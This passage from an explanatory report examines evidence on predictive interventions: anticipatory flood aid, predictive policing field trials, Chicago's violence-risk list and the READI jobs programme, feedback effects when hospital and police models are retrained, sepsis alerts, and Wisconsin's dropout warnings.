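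The estimated return also depends on livestock prices. Start Network, a group of aid organisations, says that a similar project in Mongolia cost about 120 dollars per household, roughly the price of two goats, and saved the equivalent of about seven sheep. If a goat counts as one sheep, the return is about 3.5 dollars per dollar spent. FAO's figures imply a goat price of only about 24 dollars, which would reduce the return to 1.4 dollars. The two projects may have taken place in different years, and either price could have been right at the time. But a donor comparing only the ratios would not see that much of the difference comes from the price of a goat.

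Other claims in the brochure rest on even looser comparisons. It credits early warning and anticipatory action with much lower loss of life in Somalia, citing about 118 deaths in the 2023 floods against 2,300 in a comparable event in 1997, but much else changed in the country over those 26 years.

### What early aid is for

WFP's evaluators share some of these doubts. Dunsch and colleagues write that published cost–benefit ratios vary widely and rest on theoretical modelling. They also think the Nepal trial may understate the benefits of early cash, since the money came after the flood's peak and a worse flood would have put more at risk. In the areas most flooded according to satellite data, early recipients spent more on seed and other farm inputs, and their harvests were worth about $103 more. This result is only suggestive, because the trial found no effect on farming overall.

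The agencies' better defence is that early cash does not need to leave families richer in the long run. People who judge emergency relief don't usually ask whether it still has an effect months later. WFP designed the Nepal payment to meet urgent needs during a flood, and it did that. Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?*, a blog post by Humphrey and Kurtz, argues that it is no failure if late recipients catch up, because early recipients were spared some hunger in the meantime.

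In Nepal, about 74 per cent of households in the later-payment group had an acceptable diet at the first survey, and early payment raised the share by about 8 percentage points. For every 100 households, WFP paid 11,500 dollars about six weeks earlier, and about eight more families had an acceptable diet for at least part of that time. Paying earlier costs little. The main expenses are staying prepared and making payments before floods that never come. Those payments still give poor families cash, whereas people gain nothing from an unnecessary evacuation.

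Humphrey and Kurtz conclude that agencies should decide in advance which of the two aims they have. If they want to save herds or homes, they need to make large lump-sum payments in places where people can still do something to prevent the loss. If they want to relieve hunger sooner, smaller sums may be enough, and the question is whether the earlier relief is worth any extra cost of paying early. The Nepal evaluation did not include the cost-effectiveness analysis needed to answer that. Dunsch and colleagues recommend that future evaluations collect detailed costs, including those at headquarters.

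## Field studies of predictive policing and violence prevention

Trials of early aid measure how well people cope with a flood, but trials of predictive policing must measure whether the predicted crimes became less common. Police forces have used forecasts that identify small areas where crime is likely and forecasts that rank people by their risk of involvement in a shooting.

### Crimes as aftershocks

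An earthquake raises the chance of another one nearby. A burglary seems to do the same, perhaps because burglars return to places they know. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to forecast crime. They divided the map into squares 150 metres across. In square n at time t, the expected number of crimes per day is

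λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum covers all earlier crimes in that square, at times tᵢ. The background rate μₙ reflects how much crime the square had over the past year. Each crime then adds an extra risk that starts at θω and fades at the rate ω. Over time this extra risk adds up to θ, the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or one every 50 days, and that θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.1 per day. Right after a burglary, the rate jumps to 0.03. Ten days later it has fallen to about 0.024, and after two months it is almost back to the background rate.

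Nobody knows which burglaries are aftershocks, so the software has to estimate this too. It starts with a guess at the three parameters and calculates the probability that each crime triggered each later one. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the example, if a second burglary came ten days after the first, there would be a 16 per cent chance that the first had triggered it. The model has no term for policing, so if a patrol interrupts a run of burglaries, the run looks shorter in the data.

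Every morning the software refitted the model and picked the 20 squares with the highest rates. In Southwest Division, one of the Los Angeles police areas in the trial, 97 per cent of these squares were picked again the next day and 62 per cent were picked 30 days later. This suggests that the forecast came mostly from the background rate rather than the aftershocks.

### Three trials and what they compared

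Each day in Los Angeles, a crime analyst and an algorithm each produced a map, and officers received one of the two, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The research organisation RAND evaluated a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, where police built their own statistical model of property crime (*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, 2014). Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues tested patrols guided by HunchLab, a commercial program, in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2020).

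| Trial | What the lottery assigned | Predicted areas | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | 510 days in three divisions | 20 squares of 150 metres per shift | Squares chosen by an analyst |
| Shreveport, 2012 | Six districts | 400-foot squares with at least a 40 per cent risk of property crime in a month | Overtime patrols sent to recent clusters of crime |
| Philadelphia, 2015–16 | 20 districts | Three 500-foot squares per district and shift | Ordinary policing |

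The Los Angeles and Shreveport studies compared two ways of deciding where to send patrols, so they mainly tested the forecast. The Philadelphia study compared patrols in predicted squares with no special patrols. Its result therefore combines the benefit of the forecast with the benefit of an extra police car.

In any of these cities, officers could ignore an accurate forecast or diligently patrol the wrong places. It is therefore worth asking separately whether the forecast was accurate, whether officers acted on it and whether crime fell.

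### Accuracy

Mohler and colleagues also ran silent tests, in which officers never saw the predictions, to keep patrols from affecting the results. In two police areas in Kent, England, the squares the algorithm chose contained 9.8 and 6.8 per cent of the crimes, compared with 6.8 and 4.0 per cent for the squares an analyst chose. In Southwest Division, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7 per cent and the analyst's 2.1 per cent. The Kent squares covered about 0.1 per cent of the land, so both methods did far better than chance, but both missed at least nine crimes in ten.

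The analysts were not strong competition for the algorithm. None of the three in the silent tests did significantly better than a simple map of the previous seven days of crime. The analyst in Southwest Division placed squares close to recent crimes and chose only 27 per cent of them again the next day. The algorithm may have won mainly because it used a year of data. The trial did not compare it with a plain count of the past year's crimes, which any police force could produce with a spreadsheet.

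In Philadelphia, the predicted squares and the squares next to them covered about 7 per cent of the land in the comparison districts and contained 14 per cent of the property crime. That is only twice as good as chance, but the trial made prediction unusually hard. The HunchLab software had to select three squares in every district on every shift, even though a district had no property crime during the shift on 40 per cent of days. Its developers also varied the choice of squares at random, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring.

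RAND suspects that the Shreveport forecasts added little to ordinary crime maps. The predicted hot spots changed so slowly that the police soon ran the model monthly instead of weekly.

### What the officers did

Los Angeles officers went to the squares when they had time between emergency calls and stayed about 20 minutes each visit. Each division spent about ten hours a day in the algorithm's squares and nine in the analyst's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

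In Philadelphia, some districts only told officers about the squares at roll call, while others assigned a marked or an unmarked car to them. Researchers rode in these cars on 101 shifts. Most of the cars were in their target areas at the same time for less than half of the eight-hour shift. Many streets were one-way, so drivers had to leave a square to patrol it. Officers also suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars.

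In the Shreveport trial, commanders were supposed to agree each month on what officers would do in the hot spots, but the meetings never took place. One command sent pairs of officers who stopped people for minor violations and asked them about local burglaries, while another sent single officers who also had to answer ordinary calls. Monthly hours of work fell by more than 60 per cent over the trial.

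### Whether crime fell

RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in Shreveport's three experimental districts than in the other three. In the first four months, while the effort was still high, property crime in the two districts of the more active command fell by 35 per cent relative to their comparison districts. The drop was statistically significant, but the evaluators found it by examining part of the trial after finding no significant effect overall. The extra officers may also have contributed more to the drop than the prediction map did.

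The Los Angeles trial has a better-known result, a 7.4 per cent reduction in crime. Mohler and colleagues reached this figure by estimating how crime varied with the time officers spent in the algorithm's squares. Each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week per division than the estimated 58 if officers had spent no time in the squares. Readers could easily mistake the 7.4 per cent for the difference in crime between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's.

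The lottery decided which map officers used each day, but not how long they spent in the marked squares. Officers had more time for the squares when fewer emergency calls came in, and quiet days probably also have less crime. Some of the association could therefore arise because low crime left more time for patrols. Crime also fell as patrol time rose on the analyst's days, though less steeply, and chance could easily produce the difference between the two slopes.

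A direct comparison of the days looks much less impressive. Foothill Division had 346 crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. (The published totals for Southwest leave out some of the analyst's shifts, so they do not allow a fair comparison.)

The size of the estimated effect is also hard to reconcile with how little crime happened in the squares. In Southwest Division, the algorithm's squares contained 46 crimes over 117 days when officers did not have its map, and 38 over 117 days when they did. The estimated fall of 4.3 crimes a week would come to about 72 crimes over 117 days, so most of the reduction would have to come from outside the squares. Mohler and colleagues suggest this could happen because an offender who sees an officer may lie low for several hours,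 but the trial did not test that explanation. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, the company whose predictions The Markup later checked in Plainfield.

In Philadelphia, marked cars produced the most promising result. The expected number of property crimes in and around the predicted squares was 31 per cent lower in districts that used them than in districts with ordinary policing. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so the result was not statistically significant. Crime was also about 40 per cent less likely in the eight hours after the patrols ended, which suggests that burglars had not just waited for the cars to leave, but this result was not significant either. Unmarked cars and roll-call briefings made no clear difference. In a second phase on violent crime, districts with marked cars or briefings had higher counts, but the numbers were too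 low for the differences to be strong evidence.

### Why small trials cannot settle it

Suppose a square has one crime every 50 shifts and patrols prevent a fifth of them. The rate falls from r₁ = 0.02 to r₂ = 0.016. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (r₁ + r₂)/(r₁ − r₂)²

shifts in each group, or about 17,600. That would give about 353 crimes without the patrols and 282 with them. Philadelphia had five districts in each group, with three squares each, for 90 shifts. This makes 1,350 square-shifts per group, about a thirteenth of the number needed.

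Even this calculation is too optimistic for Philadelphia, because it treats every shift as a separate trial. The experiment there randomly assigned whole districts, which differ in many ways besides the patrols. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, calculated how likely the experiment was to detect an effect. Within the predicted squares, a property crime occurred on 3.3 per cent of days in the ordinary districts and 1.3 per cent in those with marked cars. The rate was 60 per cent lower with marked cars, but the difference was only about 9 days (15 against 6).

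The title of their paper refers to Pope Francis's visit in September 2015, which limited how long the police could run the property crime phase. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated whether more time, or another change to the design, would have rescued the trial. They used a standard formula and also simulations based on the actual crime records:

| Design | Chance of detecting a 60 per cent fall, by formula | By simulation |
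|---|---|---|
| As carried out | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of 5 | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts, half with marked cars | 32% | 63% |
| Target areas 5 times larger | 36% | Over 99% |
| Target areas 15 times larger | 85% | Over 99% |

In a trial of ten districts, watching the same districts for longer does little to remove the differences between them. Such a trial has so little statistical power that a non-significant result provides almost no evidence that the patrols are ineffective.

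Larger target areas make an effect easier to detect because they contain more crime, but the calculations assume that a patrol remains just as effective when it has 15 times as much ground to cover. Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge that this is unrealistic. In their simulations, a trial with areas that large could detect a fall in crime as small as 12 per cent, so it could still detect an effect if patrols were somewhat weaker. But it would also put many more residents under extra police attention, and it would no longer test the software's main selling point, its ability to direct officers to a particular block.

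### Chicago's list of 426 people

In March 2013, the Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people at high risk of gun violence. The model behind the list used arrest records to predict who would be killed. For each person, it counted how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims, and how many victims had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. It gave more weight to recent arrests.

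The police would not choose people for the list at random, but they had left off some people with similar scores, partly because officers reviewed the names by hand. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, could therefore compare the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. They drew the comparison group from 17,754 others with at least one of these links to a homicide victim, and weighted it to match the list on age, arrests and other characteristics.

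Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely than the matched group to become victims of a shooting or a homicide. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure is based on 9 arrested people from the list and 5 from the matched group. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects. If so, the list may have helped police solve shootings without preventing any. It may also have led police to suspect people whom the model had identified as likely victims.

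The forecast did identify people in danger. Three of the 426 people on the list were killed within a year, about twice the rate among the 17,754. But Chicago had 405 homicides in that period, so protecting everyone on the list perfectly would have prevented fewer than 1 per cent of those homicides.

Hardly anyone had decided what to do with the names on the list. Commanders received no specific instructions, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two thirds of the progress presentations that Saunders and colleagues observed. In most districts, the policy amounted to more police contact with the people listed. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a well-designed programme could achieve for the same people.

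### Jobs and therapy instead of police visits

A later Chicago programme, the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI), offered men at high risk an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy, which helped them practise slowing down and reacting differently in a conflict. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,456 men to this offer or to a control group that could use other services. An algorithm selected some of the men from police records, outreach workers referred others, and the rest were leaving jail or prison.

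The programme reached men in great danger. Bhatt and colleagues report that 35 per cent of them had survived a shooting before the trial. Over the next 20 months, the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men. Of the men who received an offer, 55 per cent turned up for at least one day, about the same share as in programmes for people at much lower risk.

The main outcome, which combined three measures of serious violence, did not change significantly. One of the three, arrests for shootings and homicides, fell by 65 per cent among participants. After a correction for testing several outcomes, a difference this large would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. Bhatt and colleagues weighted each crime by its cost to society and estimated that the programme returned between 4 and 18 dollars for every dollar spent. The estimate is high because each shooting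 is extremely costly, so it depends heavily on a small number of them.

The results were much stronger among men whom outreach workers had referred. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent, and their victimisations by 43 per cent. Both results remained significant after the correction, and the researchers had planned before the trial to examine this group.

The algorithm's picks had higher predicted risk on average. But at any given level of predicted risk, the men referred by outreach workers were more often involved in shootings later, so the workers evidently knew things missing from the police records. They also considered whether a man seemed ready to change. The benefit appeared only among their referrals who also had a high predicted risk, which suggests that the two methods work best together. A forecast of danger is therefore not enough to choose who gets help,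 because a job may not protect the men most likely to be shot.

Neither study found a clear fall in shooting victims across everyone it covered, and only READI used a lottery, so it would be too simple to conclude that READI worked and the police list failed. A more certain difference is that people who were never going to be involved in a shooting got more attention from officers if they were on the police list, and a job offer if they were in READI.

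### The person who would have done nothing

Of the 426 people on the Chicago list, 29 were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. The other 397 were not, though some may have fired shots that the police never traced to them. Intervening with everyone on the list would therefore include about 14 people with no recorded involvement in a shooting for each person who had such a record.

A man among the 397 might object that he would never have shot anyone. A year in which he shot no one doesn't prove this, because an officer could claim that a visit deterred him. In the matched study, similar people who were not on the list were involved in gun violence about as often. This suggests that being on the list kept few people from gun violence, which lends his objection some support but doesn't establish what he would have done without a visit.

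In the cost and loss rule, ΔC, the extra cost of acting in vain, should include the trouble caused to a person flagged in error. A police department that counts only its officers' hours will leave this out. Saunders and colleagues note that false positives matter little when the response is cheap and harmless, but become a serious problem when it is invasive. A list with a 6.8 per cent success rate might be good enough for deciding whom to offer a job, but it is a very weak reason to treat someone as a suspect.

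### The law and new deployments

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban is fairly narrow. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if objective and verifiable facts already link the person to it. The Act classifies other police tools for predicting who will offend, and tools for predicting who will become a victim, as high-risk and requires measures such as record-keeping and human oversight. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban generally does not cover forecasts about places because they do not assess an individual.

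Chicago's first list would have been an awkward case under these rules because its model predicted who would become a victim, but the police used the list to look for suspects.

American law gives police more freedom. Saunders and colleagues noted in 2016 that a model cannot legally use race as a predictor, but can use factors that affect racial groups differently if nobody chose them for that purpose. Courts had not yet reviewed the use of predictions to single out people for extra police attention. Cities have since dropped some of the best-known systems. Chicago ended its list in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year.

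In Britain, by contrast, the government announced funding in August 2025 for an AI-based map of England and Wales that would show where crime is likely to happen. It aims to have the map running by 2030. Ministers presented it as a way to direct police and other services to places at risk of knife crime and antisocial behaviour before these problems get worse.

The best argument for such a map is that crime is concentrated. In 2021, six neighbourhoods with less than a tenth of Chicago's population had a third of its shootings, according to Bhatt and colleagues. Patrols in long-standing hot spots also have a much better record than trials of prediction software. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a review in which 80 per cent of hot-spot programmes reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. Mohler and colleagues describe an earlier Philadelphia trial in which areas with foot patrols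 for 16 hours a day, five days a week, had 23 per cent less crime than comparison areas.

This evidence supports sending officers to places with a lot of crime, which a police force can find on a map of last year's offences. To show that a forecast adds anything, the force would have to compare patrols guided by the forecast with the same number of patrols guided by that map. It would need to count crimes across the whole area, in a trial large enough to detect a modest difference.

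## Records from systems in use in hospitals, schools and police forces

A map of last year's offences depends partly on where the police patrolled, because officers record crimes that nobody else reports. Hospitals and schools that act on predictions have a similar problem, because their actions change the outcomes they record. They judge a model by comparing its forecasts with those outcomes, and often train its replacement on the same records.

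### Retraining on treated patients

Suppose a hospital's model identifies a group of patients with a 40 per cent risk of deteriorating. Doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 25 per cent, and the treatment reduces the share of the group who deteriorate to 10 per cent. At the end of the year, an analyst compares the 40 per cent forecast with the 10 per cent outcome, decides that the model overpredicts, and retrains it on the year's records. The new model gives similar patients a risk of 10 per cent, so doctors stop treating them.

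| Year | Forecast risk | Doctors treat? | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10% |

Each model in the table correctly describes the previous year but is wrong about the year in which it is used. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, simulate the same sequence and call the distortion performative bias. In the table, this bias is 30 percentage points, the difference between the risk with the system in use and without it.

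Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out where repeated retraining leads. Write ρₑ for the score that one kind of patient gets from the model trained in period e. If each model replaces the last one and learns only from the latest period, then

ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ)

where h(ρ) is the risk that remains after doctors have acted on a score of ρ. Liley and colleagues assume that each period brings new patients of the same kind, that the model fits its data perfectly, and that a higher score leads to more treatment and so to a lower risk. There is then exactly one score, z₀, that comes true when doctors act on it. If h slopes downwards at z₀ with a gradient of −1 or steeper, the scores never settle (unless they start at z₀) and end up alternating between two values, as in the table. If doctors respond gently enough to the score,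 and the risk responds gently enough to treatment, the scores converge.

Patients can be worse off after the scores converge than they were in the first year. Suppose the hospital gives treatment in proportion to the score, so that h(ρ) = 0.4 − 0.75ρ. The first model's forecast of 40 per cent again leads to 10 per cent of patients deteriorating. Later forecasts are 10, 33, 16 and 28 per cent, and they eventually settle near 23. The final forecast is accurate, but more than twice as many patients deteriorate as in the first year because the hospital treats them less. Liley and colleagues show that even when the scores converge, the hospital will not generally be making the best use of the treatment it can afford.

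Retraining can also mislead doctors about causes. If a model shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, doctors may take patients off it. A new model that compares the original prescriptions with the later admissions will then underestimate the drug's danger.

Never retraining the model doesn't solve the problem either. A fall from 40 to 10 per cent could mean that the treatment works, or that the illness has become milder and the old model is out of date. The forecasts and outcomes look the same in both cases, and Liley and colleagues think that telling them apart will usually require observing patients more often.

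### Accurate models that harm patients

A forecast of death can have the opposite effect on the records. Suppose the model in Fybish and Susnjak's mortality example gives 100 patients a 90 per cent chance of dying, and doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from all of them. All 100 die, including the ten who would have lived with treatment. The model now appears to have slightly underestimated the risk, and a retrained version will put it at 100 per cent for such patients. Unlike the error in the first example, this one never corrects itself, because no patient of this kind gets the chance to survive.

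van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a much less drastic decision can also do hidden harm. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped most.

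With some invented numbers, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and gain nothing from the treatment:

| | Survival when everyone is treated | Survival under the model's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% (untreated) |
| All patients | 50% | 40% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC is the usual measure of discrimination, which is how well a model separates people who will have an outcome from people who will not. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In the example, the rule causes ten more deaths per hundred patients, but the model's AUC rises because withholding treatment widens the gap between the two groups.

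In the first example, AUC falls because treatment works. If 20 of every 100 patients have a 40 per cent risk of deteriorating and the rest have a 10 per cent risk, the model has an AUC of 0.68 when nobody acts on its predictions. If treatment lowers the high-risk group's risk to 10 per cent, the AUC falls to 0.50. A hospital that monitored only AUC might switch the model off, even though treating the patients it flagged had cut the number who deteriorate from 16 to 10 in every 100.

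Whether a change in AUC is good news therefore depends on what the hospital did before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups:

| Before the model | With the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
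| Treat everybody | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Hospitals rarely match a single row exactly, because doctors already treat some patients and not others. But the last row resembles practice in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

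Calibration is no better as a safety check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That seems too strong, because if the hospital had instead withheld radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60 and 40 per cent and the model would have remained calibrated, but half the patients would have been spared needless side effects.

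### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early antibiotics can save the patient, so many hospitals use software that alerts staff when someone seems to be developing it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises an outside evaluation of one widely used commercial system, which did poorly across 38,455 hospital stays. The system flagged 33 per cent of the patients who had sepsis, and 12 per cent of those it flagged had the condition. Its AUC was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

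van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like these may partly reflect successful treatment. The published figures put a limit on how much it could explain. For every 100 recorded cases of sepsis, they imply 33 hits, 67 misses and about 242 false alarms. If prompt treatment had prevented sepsis in 34 of those 242 patients, the true hit rate would have been 50 per cent. For a hit rate of 80 per cent, treatment would have to have prevented it in 235 of them. Success may have hidden some of the system's skill, but it can't have hidden a very good alarm.

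A newer model did much better in *Development and validation of a machine learning model*. Over three weeks in five hospitals, it detected 91 per cent of 98 septic patients and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the other 1,798. It had been about as accurate in tests before the hospitals used it. This stability would be worrying if the alerts were meant to stop people from developing sepsis, but an alert can also save a patient who already has sepsis by getting antibiotics to her sooner, and the records still count her as septic. Accuracy could therefore stay the same whether the alerts saved many lives or everyone ignored them.

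In a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, patients were 18.7 per cent less likely to die if staff confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates this study at serious risk of bias. Staff probably respond faster when a patient is more clearly infected or when the shift has enough nurses, and both could affect survival with or without an alert.

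The same review describes another study that compared deaths before and after a hospital system introduced a deep-learning alert. Deaths were 17 per cent lower than a statistical model predicted from the mix of patients, the season and the existing trend. This is better evidence than a comparison of prompt staff with slow staff, but the 17 per cent would also include the effect of any other improvement in care at the same time.

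*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* gives a plausible explanation for the fall. The alerts went to nurses in the emergency department, who passed about 55 per cent of them on to doctors. Patients whose alerts reached doctors were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The alerts may also have made staff more aware of sepsis in general, which could have helped patients the model never flagged.

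Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether an alert saves lives by randomly choosing which care providers receive it, then comparing how all the patients in the two groups fare. They criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor mainly predictive performance after approval, because a harmful model could pass that check.

### Crimes that police find because they are there

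Police records contain crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover. Residents report burglaries whether or not police patrol the area, but officers discover drug offences mostly in the places they patrol. Software trained on discovered crimes can therefore keep sending officers back to the same area. It sends them where many offences have been recorded, and they find more there. Similar offences elsewhere go unrecorded, so the area looks even worse by comparison.

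Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland, California, in 2016. They combined past police records with an artificial population whose drug use matched public health surveys. When they fed discovered offences back into the PredPol algorithm, its predictions moved away from the actual pattern of drug use and kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods.

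*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the result with an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for an area, and each ball for a crime recorded there. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the officer will generally not end up dividing her time equally between them. Her long-run share of visits to each area depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck in the early draws. Ensign and colleagues prove that if she instead finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other, she will eventually spend all her time in the second.

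This result can take a very long time to appear. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, officers would have to discover roughly 300,000 crimes before the second area got even two thirds of the visits. The loop ran much faster in simulations based on Oakland, where the gap between areas was larger and old records gradually dropped out. Based on estimated rates of drug use, the area with the most recorded crime should have had 57 per cent of the patrols when paired with the area in second place, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all of them.

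Counting reported crimes as well as those police discover greatly weakens the feedback loop. If both kinds count equally and reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of patrols instead of the correct 57. The remaining error is small, but the assumption about reporting is optimistic, because people in some areas report a far smaller share of crimes than people in others.

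Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the prediction software unchanged. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one area and 10 per cent to another, then before training the model the police would randomly discard 90 per cent of the crimes officers discover in the first area and 10 per cent of those they discover in the second. The remaining records reflect the two areas' crime rates. In simulations, this kept PredPol's predictions close to the correct shares, although they still varied a lot from run to run. The correction requires the police to discard much of their data, and it can't repair records that were biased for other reasons.

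Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, reply that this loop does not apply to the software in the Los Angeles trial. The software learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, and not from arrests. The researchers compared arrests on days when officers had the algorithm's map with arrests on days when they had an analyst's. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days, either in the police divisions as a whole or inside the squares marked on the maps.

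Arrests inside the marked squares roughly doubled with the algorithm's map, but those squares also contained more crime. Arrests per crime were almost the same in Southwest, at 10.7 per cent with the algorithm and 10.3 per cent with the analyst. The rate was lower with the algorithm in North Hollywood (5.6 against 7.0 per cent) and Foothill (8.5 against 14.9 per cent). The North Hollywood difference could be due to chance, but the Foothill difference probably was not. Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly.

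This is good evidence that switching from the analyst's map to the algorithm's did not change who was arrested, but much weaker evidence about feedback. Both maps sent officers to places with a lot of crime, so arrests could be equally biased under both, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. The lottery also switched maps from day to day, while a feedback loop builds up over months in records that include both the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Any distortion would therefore affect both kinds of day, and comparing them would not reveal it.

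The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if a police force trains such a model on arrests or on crimes that officers choose whether to pursue. The simulations and the trial used essentially the same algorithm, so the type of record seems to matter more.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a forecast of whether each middle school pupil would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts with the records of about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk.

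The forecasts clearly identified pupils in difficulty, but it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the warnings helped them. Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label "ought to be a self-negating prophecy", meaning that it should prompt help that prevents the predicted outcome.

They tested this by comparing pupils just above and just below a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. The system estimated each pupil's chance of graduating on time and added a margin of error, usually about 3 points. If the result was below 78.5 per cent, the pupil got a high-risk label. Pupils at 78.4 and 78.6 are almost equally likely to graduate, but only the first gets the label. If the labels help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off, with pupils just below it doing better than the general trend predicts.

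Perdomo and colleagues fitted this equation to pupils within one percentage point of the cut-off:

Y = α + τ·B + β·(u − t)·B + γ·(u − t)

Y is 1 if the pupil graduated on time, u is the adjusted score, t is the cut-off, and B is 1 for pupils below it. The terms with β and γ allow the chance of graduating on time to rise with the score at a different rate on each side of the cut-off. The coefficient τ is the jump in that chance at the cut-off.

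| Change of label | Estimated gain in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

The data are compatible with a gain of 4.8 points, but also with no gain. A 4.8-point gain would be impressive for a label on a web page, since it is roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile of graduation rates and one at the 85th. The study had hundreds of thousands of records, but fewer than 1 per cent of the pupils were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to be included in the comparison. It would have needed about four times as many of these pupils to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of that size. Including pupils further from the cut-off would enlarge the sample but make the pupils above the cut-off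 less similar to those below it.

The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off. This is plausible in Wisconsin, because the state calculated the scores from more than 40 pieces of information and a school could not easily move a pupil across the cut-off. But the result applies only to pupils near the cut-off, not to a pupil with a 30 per cent chance of graduating, who may need much more help. It also leaves out any benefit that schools got from looking at the scores themselves.

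Nobody can say exactly what the label led to because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. In an earlier trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, schools that adopted a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. Perdomo and colleagues report that those schools had great difficulty putting the system into practice.

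The Wisconsin scores were also too pessimistic. White pupils given about a 35 per cent chance of graduating did so about 80 per cent of the time. Most of that 45-point gap must be forecasting error rather than an effect of the warnings, because it is more than nine times the estimated effect of the label. The error also varied by group. Non-White pupils who graduated 80 per cent of the time had scores of about 60 per cent, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have put them behind White pupils who were no more likely to drop out.

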